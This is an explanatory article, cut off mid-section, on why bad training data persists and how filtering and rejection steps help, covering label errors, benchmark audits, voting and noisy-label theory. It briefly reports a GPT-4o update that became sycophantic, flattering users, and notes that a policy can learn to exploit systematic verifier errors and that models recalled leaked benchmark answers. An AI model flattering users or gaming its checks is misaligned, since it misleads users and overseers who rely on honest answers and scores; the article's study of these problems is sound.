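# Why bad training data persists in machine learning, and what filtering and rejection can do about it

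## What counts as bad training data

Machine learning builds software by having a program, called the model, learn its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Someone who wants software that recognises tigers collects photographs of tigers and other things, labels each one, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. Each item the model learns from is a training example, such as a labelled photograph, a web page, a person's rating of a chatbot's answer, or a record of an action and the score it received.

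Training data is bad when its contents or gaps leave the finished model worse at its job than better data would have. The model is trained only on the examples, so if a photograph of a tiger is labelled "cheetah", training pushes the model towards "cheetah" just as correct labels push it towards correct answers. Developers respond by curating the data, which means choosing, correcting, weighting or removing examples before or during training. When there is too much data for people to read, they use a filter, which is a rule or a second model that selects which examples to keep.

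### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The computing proverb for this is "garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO), but the idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures. He said he could not understand what confusion of ideas led to the question.

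Reference works usually credit the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* is the fullest account of that attribution, and it makes the claim look weak. In 2004 Fuechsel wrote in a blog comment that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 and had believed ever since that he coined it, but he ended by asking, "Did I?" In August 2007 an anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia as fact, and another editor marked it as unsourced. A book repeated the claim three years later, and in 2011 the Wikipedia article began citing that book as its source.

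Nobody knows who coined "garbage in, garbage out", but the date Fuechsel gave for his own use is too late for him to have been the first. On 10 November 1957 the *Hammond Times* of Indiana ran an article about army mathematicians that listed the phrase and its abbreviation among their new terms. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints a long extract. William Mellin, the programmer in the article, did not claim to have invented the phrase. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, adds a 1959 use by an unnamed consultant in *Business Quarterly*. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the phrase was modelled on the accountants' terms LIFO (last in, first out) and FIFO (first in, first out).

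Mellin was talking about sloppy programming. By 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to the information people feed into a machine, the sense that stuck. In machine learning the two senses are nearly the same, because examples determine much of the behavior that a programmer's instructions used to determine. Word Histories also reprints a complaint from December 1961, in which a reader of the *Los Angeles Times* accused data-processing staff of hiding behind the word. He wrote that a proper system would have controls on its input, processing and output, and filters are one such control.

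The proverb "garbage in, garbage out" is misleading in one respect. A calculator given one wrong figure returns a wrong sum, but a model trained on a thousand examples, ten of them wrong, may still answer correctly because the other 990 outweigh them. Whether the correct examples outweigh the wrong ones depends on the kind of error.

### Four ways of learning from examples

In the tiger case, the examples are labelled data. Given an input, the model assigns a probability to each possible label, and training raises the probability of whichever label the dataset gives. Even standard datasets contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, the data that developers hold back to measure a model. Its estimate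 is about 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, so the next word serves as the label. Because nobody has to annotate the text, pretraining, the first and largest training stage, can draw on a large part of the public web, but every misprint in that text becomes a label too. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces one such misprint, "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The phrase seems to have begun when software digitising two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later it appeared in papers from Iran, probably through a translation error, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Given fragments of the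 original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the phrase most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, though they could not inspect the companies' data to confirm it.

Human ratings are a third kind of example. People score or compare a model's answers, and developers either reward the model with those ratings directly or first train a reward model to predict the score a person would give. A rating records what pleased someone, which is close to what the developer wants but not the same. In an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. The updated model became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. The company's early assessment was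 that several changes, including the clicks, may have combined to cause this. Willison (2025) quotes its view that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The evidence against the clicks is therefore suggestive at best, but the case illustrates how ratings could be bad training data even if each one accurately recorded what the user liked.

Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model acts and then receives a score. The model is called a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, such as writing out the answer to a mathematics problem. A verifier, a program or model that checks the answer, gives a score of 1 if it finds the answer correct and 0 if not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual procedure, in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same problem and training favours those that score above the group's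 average. Suppose it writes eight answers, four of them correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects one of the four. The average score is then 3/8. The rejected answer scores 0, so training pushes the policy away from it as strongly as from each of the four wrong answers.

Even a trivial change in form can cause a verifier to reject a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran them through four common verifiers. Some accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the verifiers, counting only the kinds of answer each claimed to handle. Because a program produced the rewrites, these figures do not show how often a real model's correct answers are rejected in this way.

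### Five kinds of defect

Wrong labels are the most familiar defect, and they include misleading ratings and mistaken rewards. Rejecting a label doesn't always establish the right one. Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect ImageNet photograph to five workers and counted its label as wrong when fewer than three agreed with it. Of the 2,916 labels counted as wrong, about half had no agreed replacement. A majority chose the replacement proposed by the researchers' software in only 1,428 cases. In 597 cases most workers saw both the original object and the proposed one, in 293 they saw neither, and in the remaining 598 no majority formed.

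An example can also have a corrupted input, even if its label is correct. For instance, a finger may cover the camera lens, or a scanner may run two columns of text together. The distinction between wrong labels and corrupted inputs is less clear in text prediction, because each word is the label for the words before it and part of the input for the words after it.

Duplicated text can be bad training data even when each copy is flawless on its own. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a single 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. The repetition gives that sentence a weight in training that nobody chose, and a filter that judges each document separately cannot detect it.

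Missing cases are examples that should be in the dataset but are not. A model trained only on daytime photographs of tigers may fail to recognize them at night, even if the photographs contain no errors. Filtering cannot add the missing examples, and a careless filter can create more gaps by removing unusual examples along with bad ones.

Planted material is data that someone adds on purpose to make the trained model behave in a way its developer did not intend. This intent distinguishes it from other bad data. It may take the form of a wrong label or many duplicates, but unlike the result of a scanner fault, it can be deliberately disguised as good data.

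### Random and systematic error

Any of these defects can occur at random or in a pattern, and the difference often matters more than how many examples are affected. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tiger photographs are mislabelled. If the wrong labels are scattered at random over ImageNet's other 999 categories, no wrong label collects more than a few photographs, while "tiger" has 800. Ten times as many photographs would only make the majority clearer. But if the 200 are all the photographs taken at night, and all are labelled "cheetah", a model learns the same mistake from every example of a tiger in the dark, and ten times as many photographs supply ten times as much evidence for it. Systematic errors like this recur on the same kind of input, so more data does not average them out.

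Much real label noise lies somewhere between the two. Northcutt and colleagues observe that a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player, and their human checks confirmed that the errors in common test sets are mainly systematic. If annotators occasionally confuse the two animals, in any sort of photograph, "tiger" is still the most common label for tigers. But a model that outputs probabilities will keep assigning too high a probability to "cheetah", even with more training data.

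Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for verifiers. An error is random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, its probability doesn't depend on the question or on what the answer looks like. It is systematic if it depends on something in the answer, such as its format or a keyword. An average can make a systematic error look like an occasional slip. One of Xin's four verifiers accepted 16.0% of 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected every such answer when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, because it tolerated a gap of one part in ten thousand. A policy can learn to exploit a rule like this, but not random errors.

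### Good for what?

In the survey *Data Quality Awareness*, Dong, Sahri and Palpanas draw on the older database notion of quality as "fitness for use". They point out that data can be accurate and complete and still harm a model, for instance when it records past discrimination or when test questions have leaked into the training set.

Whether an item is bad training data depends on what the model is for. A photograph of two animals is a poor example for a model that must name one animal, but a good one for a model that lists everything in the picture. Misspelt text is useful for training a spelling corrector, even though it is noise for a model that writes encyclopedia articles. Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword filter against "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete articles explaining that the phrase is a mistake. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer that rests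 on faulty reasoning deserves its reward if the developer cares only about the result, but Gupta and Joshi count it as a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning. An error rate is meaningful only after someone has decided what counts as an error.

### What a rejection step lets through

A rejection step is any point at which a pipeline checks an example, an answer or an action and discards it if it fails. Once we have decided what counts as bad, two numbers describe any such step. The true acceptance rate, A, is the share of good items that the step accepts, so it wrongly discards a share 1 − A of them. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of bad items that it wrongly accepts.

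What a developer usually wants to know is the purity of the result, the share of accepted items that are good. That depends on a third number, b, the share of good items before the check. Of N items, bN are good, and the step keeps bAN of them. The other (1 − b)N are bad, and it keeps (1 − b)FN of those. Divide the good items kept by all the items kept, and N cancels:

purity = bA / (bA + (1 − b)F)

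Take 1,000 answers of which 300 are good, with A at 90% and F at 10%. The step keeps 270 good answers and 70 bad ones, so purity is 270/340, or 79%. A checker that is right nine times out of ten has left a batch in which one answer in five is wrong. The reason is that bad answers were in the majority to begin with, and the result gets much worse as good ones become scarcer:

| Good answers in 1,000 | Good kept | Bad kept | Purity |
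|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Equivalently, the ratio of good to bad items after the check is the ratio before it multiplied by A/F, so 3:7 becomes 27:7 in the worked case. If A equals F, the check shrinks the batch without making it purer. When A is already high, lowering F can raise purity more than raising A further. In the worked case, raising A from 90% to 100% lifts purity only from 79% to 81%, while halving F to 5% lifts it to 89%.

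*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) applies purity, under its statistical name of precision, to a system in which one language model writes answers until another accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the purity. The paper defines "verifier gain" as purity minus the initial share of correct answers. In the case above, the gain is 49 percentage points. In tests on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, the gains calculated in advance tracked the measured gains, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

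Purity doesn't count the good answers that filtering discards. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one set of tests but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At those rates, it would keep about 182 good answers and 14 bad ones from the same 1,000. Purity would rise to 93%, but about 118 good answers would be lost, compared with 30 before. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily the developer can get more good answers.

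A checker's A and F also depend on which answers it is checking. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without an answer key caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them grew stronger. The share fell from 68% to 17%, so F rose from 32% to 83%. The same verifier rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems but 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Filtering a batch with such a verifier therefore removes about half of the correct answers to hard problems, and a developer who measures only purity will not notice.

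## How errors enter datasets and why they stay

Collecting an example usually takes much less work than checking it. When Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers check suspect ImageNet labels, the workers spent about five seconds on each photograph. Expert reviewers, who looked up unfamiliar categories online, spent 67 seconds. At the experts' speed, one person would need about 930 hours to go through the 50,000 photographs in the validation set once. A single review of each photograph is also not enough. At least two experts looked at each photograph in the expert sample, and they agreed on only 77% of them, so they had to go over the rest again together.

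### Data cascades

The people who build models often have little reason to spend time on data work. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in 2020 with 53 practitioners, 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. All of them worked on systems, such as cancer detection or landslide warning, whose failures could do serious harm. They said that new models lead to publications and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and rarely rewarded. Their training had not prepared them for data work either. University courses used small, clean datasets, but 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

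The researchers call the result a data cascade, a series of compounding events in which a problem with the data causes damage later on. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more. The most common kind, reported by 54.7%, began when a model trained on tidy data was used in the messier physical world. Another kind, reported by 43.4%, began when developers made decisions about the data that required specialist knowledge, such as a doctor's or a ranger's. Interviewees also reported cascades caused by conflicting incentives (32.1%) and poor documentation between organisations (20.8%).

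Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the model was in use. One team used noise-free images to train a model to detect eye disease, and it failed in practice when images had small specks of dust. Such faults were hard to catch earlier because teams had no direct measure of a dataset's quality. They measured the model's accuracy instead, and accuracy on clean test images doesn't show how a model will perform on dusty ones. By the time the problem surfaced, some teams had to discard whole datasets or abandon the project.

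The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described a cascade, not the share of projects that have one. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals and relied on interviewees' own accounts, so the study is better evidence of how cascades happen than of how common they are.

### Labels that stand in for something else

One interviewee in India had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers said the predicted places were wrong, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. The model had been trained to predict recorded poaching rather than all poaching. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that acting on the predictions could have concentrated patrols in some areas and driven poachers to others. It might also have biased the next dataset, because patrols mostly record attacks in the areas they visit.

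Developers accept stand-ins like this because the thing they want is expensive or impossible to record. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) describes a dataset of skin lesions in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases, but physicians decide by consensus which lesions count as benign. The published data does not show how strongly the physicians agreed. A "benign" label therefore means that they thought the lesion was harmless, and if they all missed a cancer, comparing the label with their opinions would not reveal the error.

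### Disagreement with no right answer

Some items have no single correct label, such as the ImageNet photographs that show two objects from the dataset's list of labels. Opinions in text are even harder to label. Northcutt and colleagues counted the labels of 725 film reviews in the IMDB dataset as wrong, and 552 of those reviews had no agreed replacement label. A review that praises the acting but ridicules the plot doesn't clearly fit either of the dataset's two labels, "positive" and "negative".

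Asking more people doesn't necessarily settle disagreements about labels. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often persisted with more ratings and with different amounts of context. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that treating all such variation as noise assumes a single truth that may not exist. If a dataset has room for only one label per item, its makers have to choose one answer and discard the rest. A model trained on that dataset can't distinguish a unanimous label from one that won by a single vote. The same problem arises when people choose between two answers from a chatbot.

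### Changes after collection

Training data can also be right when someone collects it and misleading later. The interviewees gave Sambasivan and colleagues examples involving equipment, surroundings and people:

- A road-safety system in India stopped detecting traffic violations after slight movements of its cameras.
- A landslide detector that compared images from before and after an event mistook new houses, roads and vegetation for landslides.
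- A model of the COVID-19 pandemic needed entirely different assumptions on day 100 from those on day 1, because people's behaviour had changed.

Rechecking the original labels would not have helped in any of these cases, since they were still correct for the data the team had collected. A few practitioners therefore monitored incoming data and retrained their models when it changed. Others, more rarely, deliberately added noisy images to the training data. One healthcare developer said this lowered the quality of the dataset but made the model more robust.

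### AI-written text

Language models add another source of error, because text collected as human writing may have come from a model. Someone who publishes an article drafted with a model that has learned "vegetative electron microscopy" could unintentionally put the phrase back on the web, where the next crawl will collect it. The error can then re-enter datasets from many pages that look independent. Training repeatedly on model output can compound the damage.

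Errors also enter through annotators. An annotator paid a fixed sum per item can save time by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its answer, which gives the developer a model's judgement instead of the human judgement they paid for. Ordinary checks for blank answers, spelling mistakes and nonsense may miss this, because a chatbot's answer is likely to be fluent even when it is wrong. The chatbot's errors are also more likely to be systematic than a tired person's, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

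### Faulty tests hide faulty training data

Developers usually judge training data by testing the finished model. But the test set often comes from the same process as the training set and contains the same mistakes. Suppose annotators labelled every tiger photographed at night as a cheetah in both sets. A model that had learned the mistake would then score higher on those photographs than one that recognised the tigers.

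Northcutt and colleagues estimated how common real label errors are in ten test sets. They used a method called confident learning to flag labels to which a trained model assigned low probability. Crowd workers then checked all the flagged items in most datasets and a random sample in the largest. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches.

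These rates are lower bounds, because the crowd workers saw only what the software had flagged. To estimate what it had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, including 1,000 that the software had passed. They counted 16% of those 1,000 labels as wrong. Because the software had passed 89% of the whole set, the true error rate may be nearer 20% than 6%. But much of the increase depends on what counts as an error, because in more than half of the unflagged cases counted as wrong, the experts judged that the given label and another one both applied.

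The researchers then compared 34 ImageNet models on the original labels and on the corrected ones. The corrections left the ranking largely unchanged over the whole test set, but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled photographs that had a clear replacement label. NASNet-large, a high-capacity model, fell from 1st place to 29th on those photographs, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. NASNet-large had led by reproducing the wrong labels. Thirteen models trained on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, showed the same pattern.

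Those photographs made up only 2.9% of the set used for this comparison, too few to change the overall ranking of the models. To test how a noisier set would affect the ranking, the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random. Once the mislabelled share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company whose data is that noisy could choose the worse model and never find out, because it would see only the scores on the original labels.

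It is unclear why the larger models did worse. They may fit the errors in the training data more closely, or researchers may have spent years choosing designs that happened to score well on this test. The reversal may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the software used a ResNet-50 to propose the replacement labels. This favors models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to 2nd.

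### The 2026 audits

Newer benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) can contain more errors than ImageNet. Three audits in 2026 examined programming and mathematics benchmarks, and their results are easy to misread because the auditors selected problems differently.

| Benchmark | Problems reviewed in depth | How the auditors chose them | Found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 |
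| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath | Tiers 1 to 4, about 350 problems | No selection described | 42% of the total |

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in real software to fix, then runs tests on the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, each reviewed by at least six engineers. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so correct fixes that lacked it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

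The 59.4% applies only to the problems that a strong model struggled with, where one would expect to find impossible ones, though The Decoder reported it as the share of all the benchmark's tasks. It comes to about 82 problems, so if the 362 problems outside that group were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The actual rate is probably somewhat higher, because a problem whose tests accept wrong answers would be unlikely to appear among a model's failures.

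OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. A developer looking only at the score would have mistaken the effect of leaked test material in the training data for an improvement in the model's programming skill.

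OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a filter that flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 286 broken, and a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That lower range leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient, which OpenAI counted.

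The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorization. So besides limiting scores, the errors gave models credit they may not have earned.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, is the most instructive of the three. Its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, had other experts review every problem and then reviewed a random subsample again. The second review found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an original estimate of the error rate of 7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers followed up,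 and the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones.

Random sampling was the right way to choose problems for a second review, so the low early estimate probably came from errors the reviewers missed. Few people can check such problems, and each takes hours or days to solve. Strong models gave Epoch AI another way to find errors. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found issues with two problems that the model should have received credit for solving. A weaker model's wrong answers would not have prompted anyone to recheck the answer key.

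### Asking several people

The obvious remedy is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

That reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the cost. Five annotators would reduce it to 5.8%.

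How much majority voting helps depends on whether annotators make their mistakes independently. If three annotators who are each right 80% of the time misunderstand the instructions in the same way and get the same items wrong, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Real cases are likely to fall between full independence and complete overlap. Suppose all annotators are wrong about the same 10% of items, and are right often enough on the rest to average 80%. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 90%. Voting lowers accuracy on items that most people get wrong. If each annotator independently has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three has only a 35.2% chance. Annotators who consult the same chatbot are an extreme case of shared error, because three matching labels may all come from the same chatbot answer.

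SWE-bench Verified shows that careful reviewers can miss the same errors. Three software experts independently reviewed each of its 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair tests and vague descriptions, which left 500 problems. At least 82 of those were still faulty. If the experts had missed faults independently of one another, each would have had to miss a large share of them for so many to survive. More likely, some faults are hard for anyone to see until a good solution fails the test.

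Outsiders often can't tell how much checking a dataset received. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 200 papers that applied machine learning, 45 of which involved original labelling by people. Thirty-one of those 45 did not give enough information to show how many people labelled each item. Eight used one person per item, and only six reported using two or three.

### Keeping the individual labels

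Even where majority voting works, it discards information about how much annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a blurred animal a tiger. The majority label from nine annotators will be "tiger" about 90% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns to assign "tiger" a probability of 90% instead of 70%. The model is then badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match the real frequencies. Adding annotators makes the calibration worse, because the majority label is then "tiger" even more often.

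Cheng and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to work out when this matters. Each item has a score t, which is zero at the boundary between two labels and moves further from zero as the item gets clearer. An annotator gives the correct label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−|t|)), which is 50% at the boundary and close to 100% for obvious cases. The researchers compare learning the boundary from all m labels for each item with learning it from only the majority label.

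If the formula describes the annotators correctly, keeping every label is better than keeping only the majority label. With m annotators per example, the variance of the estimated boundary shrinks roughly as 1/m when training uses every label, but only as 1/√m when it uses majority labels. Going from one annotator to nine therefore cuts the variance about ninefold in the first case and about threefold in the second. Training on every label also gives calibrated probabilities, whereas training on majority labels exaggerates the scores by a factor that grows with √m.

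The advantage of training on all the labels over majority voting can disappear if the formula is wrong, for instance when some annotators are much more careful than others but the training procedure treats them alike. Extra labels then stop improving the estimate that uses all of them, while the majority-vote estimate keeps improving at its slower rate. Majority voting is therefore safer for a developer who knows little about the annotators. Estimating each annotator's reliability can recover some of what voting loses. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, models trained on all the labels were better calibrated and made fewer classification errors.

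Cheng and colleagues argue that dataset publishers should generally release each annotator's labels, because users can compute the majority label from them but can't recover them from the majority label. But their analysis assumes that every annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every item that is not exactly on the decision boundary. When most annotators share a mistake, models trained on either kind of label learn it.

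## What wrong labels do to a trained model

Wrong labels do the least damage when they fall at random. In the simplest case, there are two classes, say tigers and cheetahs, and annotators pick the wrong one with the same probability q for every photograph. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) shows how a learner can cope with such errors. Its example is a customs officer who spends some time searching every traveller to learn how to recognise smugglers. The officer sometimes misses contraband, or blames an innocent traveller for contraband that someone else hid in their luggage.

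An officer whose searches were always accurate could reject any rule that contradicted even one case. If some searches were wrong, the officer might reject every rule this way, including the right one. Angluin and Laird's learner instead picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

### Random flips

To see why this works, take a classifier with a true error of e, meaning that it gets a share e of all items wrong. It disagrees with the given label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − q), or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)q. If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. So

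measured error = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e

With 20% of labels flipped, classifiers with true errors of 0%, 5% and 10% have measured errors of 20%, 23% and 26%. All three look far worse than they are, but their ranking is still correct. The ranking stays correct for any fraction q of flipped labels below one half, because measured error rises with true error at a rate of 1 − 2q, which is then positive. At exactly one half, every classifier has a measured error of 50%, and the labels contain no information.

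Label noise narrows the measured gaps between classifiers. A true difference of 5 percentage points appears as 3 points when 20% of labels are flipped and as 1 point when 40% are. The uncertainty in a measured error rate falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a 1-point gap takes about 25 times as many labels as detecting a 5-point gap. In general, if a fraction q of labels is flipped, the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 2.8 times as many at 20% and 100 times at 45%.

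Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a bound of this form. If a learner chooses among H rules, one of which is perfect, then

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2q)²)

examples are enough to find a rule with a true error below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rules, an error below 10% and a probability of 95%, m is about 2,100 at q = 0, 5,900 at 20% flips and 53,000 at 40%. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary. When the labels are known to be perfect, Angluin and Laird's count for the same task is only about 100, so the bound is a better guide to how the cost grows with q than to how many examples a project needs. Nor do enough examples make the search easy. Angluin and Laird also gave evidence that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general.

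### Correcting for known flip rates

Annotators may confuse two classes more often in one direction than in the other. Suppose they label 40% of tigers "cheetah" but never label a cheetah "tiger". If the photographs are clear enough for some classifier to be perfect, that classifier still has the lowest measured error. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) notes that the original proof extends to two flip rates under one upper limit. But if a photograph is blurred and the animal is a tiger with probability p, its label is "tiger" with probability 0.6p, which exceeds one half only when p exceeds 83%. A classifier trained on these labels would answer "cheetah" even when the animal was three times as likely to be a tiger as a cheetah.

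Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, offer two remedies for flip rates that the developer knows. Both change the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Call the classes + and −, and let ρ₊ be the share of + items with the wrong label and ρ₋ the share of − items with the wrong label. For a model's output t, the first remedy replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

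ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(t, −) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(t, −) − ρ₋ ℓ(t, +)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose 20% of tigers are labeled "cheetah" and 20% of cheetahs are labeled "tiger", and a model is fairly sure that a photograph shows a tiger. Its ordinary loss is 0.1 if the label is "tiger" and 2.3 if the label is "cheetah". The corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. If the animal is a tiger, the label is "tiger" 80% of the time and "cheetah" 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.1, the same as the ordinary loss with the true label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.54. The two correction formulas come from solving two equations, one for each class, that require the average corrected loss to equal the ordinary loss with the true label.

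The second remedy weights the ordinary loss by label. When annotators mislabel 40% of tigers and no cheetahs, a mistake on an item labelled "tiger" gets a weight of 0.7 and a mistake on one labelled "cheetah" gets 0.3. This moves the probability of a tiger above which the model predicts "tiger" from 83% back to 50%.

Neither remedy restores the lost information. The first divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which enlarges the losses, so each example has a larger effect on the model, whether its label is right or wrong. When 40% of the labels in each class are flipped, the divisor is only 0.2. Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected loss on a heart-disease dataset of 270 cases, and accuracy fell from 83.0% with 20% of labels flipped to 57.0% with 40% flipped. Always guessing the larger class would have scored about 56%. On an artificial dataset with two input variables, by contrast, an ordinary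 classifier with no correction scored 88.5% with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 90.8% with clean labels.

Developers seldom know the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues tuned them on held-out noisy data, and also tested the effect of misstating them. Across six datasets, average accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates, though it fell as the misstatement grew. This was a fairly gentle test, because the true rates were equal and both were misstated by the same amount. If a developer overstates two equal rates equally, the model's probabilities become too extreme but the boundary stays at 50%. Misjudging the balance between the rates is worse, because it moves the boundary. If a developer assumes 20% flips in both classes when the truth is 40% for tigers and none for cheetahs, the boundary sits at an 83% probability of tiger, and more data won't correct it.

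The correction also assumes that every tiger is equally likely to get a wrong label. Natarajan and colleagues left errors that depend on the individual example for future work. Diochnos discusses one such kind of error, called Massart noise, in which the flip rate varies from item to item but stays below one half. A perfect classifier, if there is one, still has the lowest measured error, but the ranking of the others can change. Suppose annotators make no mistakes on daytime photographs and flip 40% of labels on night ones. Classifier A gets 4% of all photographs wrong, all in daylight, which adds 4 points to its measured error. Classifier B gets 6% wrong, all at night, which adds only 6 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 points. Training would select B even though it makes more mistakes.

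### Systematic errors

When the labels for some kind of input are wrong more than half the time, more data makes the model worse. Suppose a learner is deciding whether a group of similar photographs shows tigers or cheetahs. It starts with even odds and assumes that each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. Each "tiger" label then multiplies the odds of tigers by four (0.8/0.2), and each "cheetah" label divides them by four.

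All the animals are in fact tigers. In daylight, the assumption that 80% of labels are correct holds, so ten photographs typically get eight "tiger" labels and two "cheetah" labels, and the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favor of tigers. At night, annotators mistake 60% of the tigers for cheetahs, so ten photographs typically get four "tiger" labels and six "cheetah" labels, and the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of cheetahs.

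| Photographs | Probability of "tiger", daylight (20% wrong) | Probability of "tiger", night (60% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 5.9% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 0.4% |

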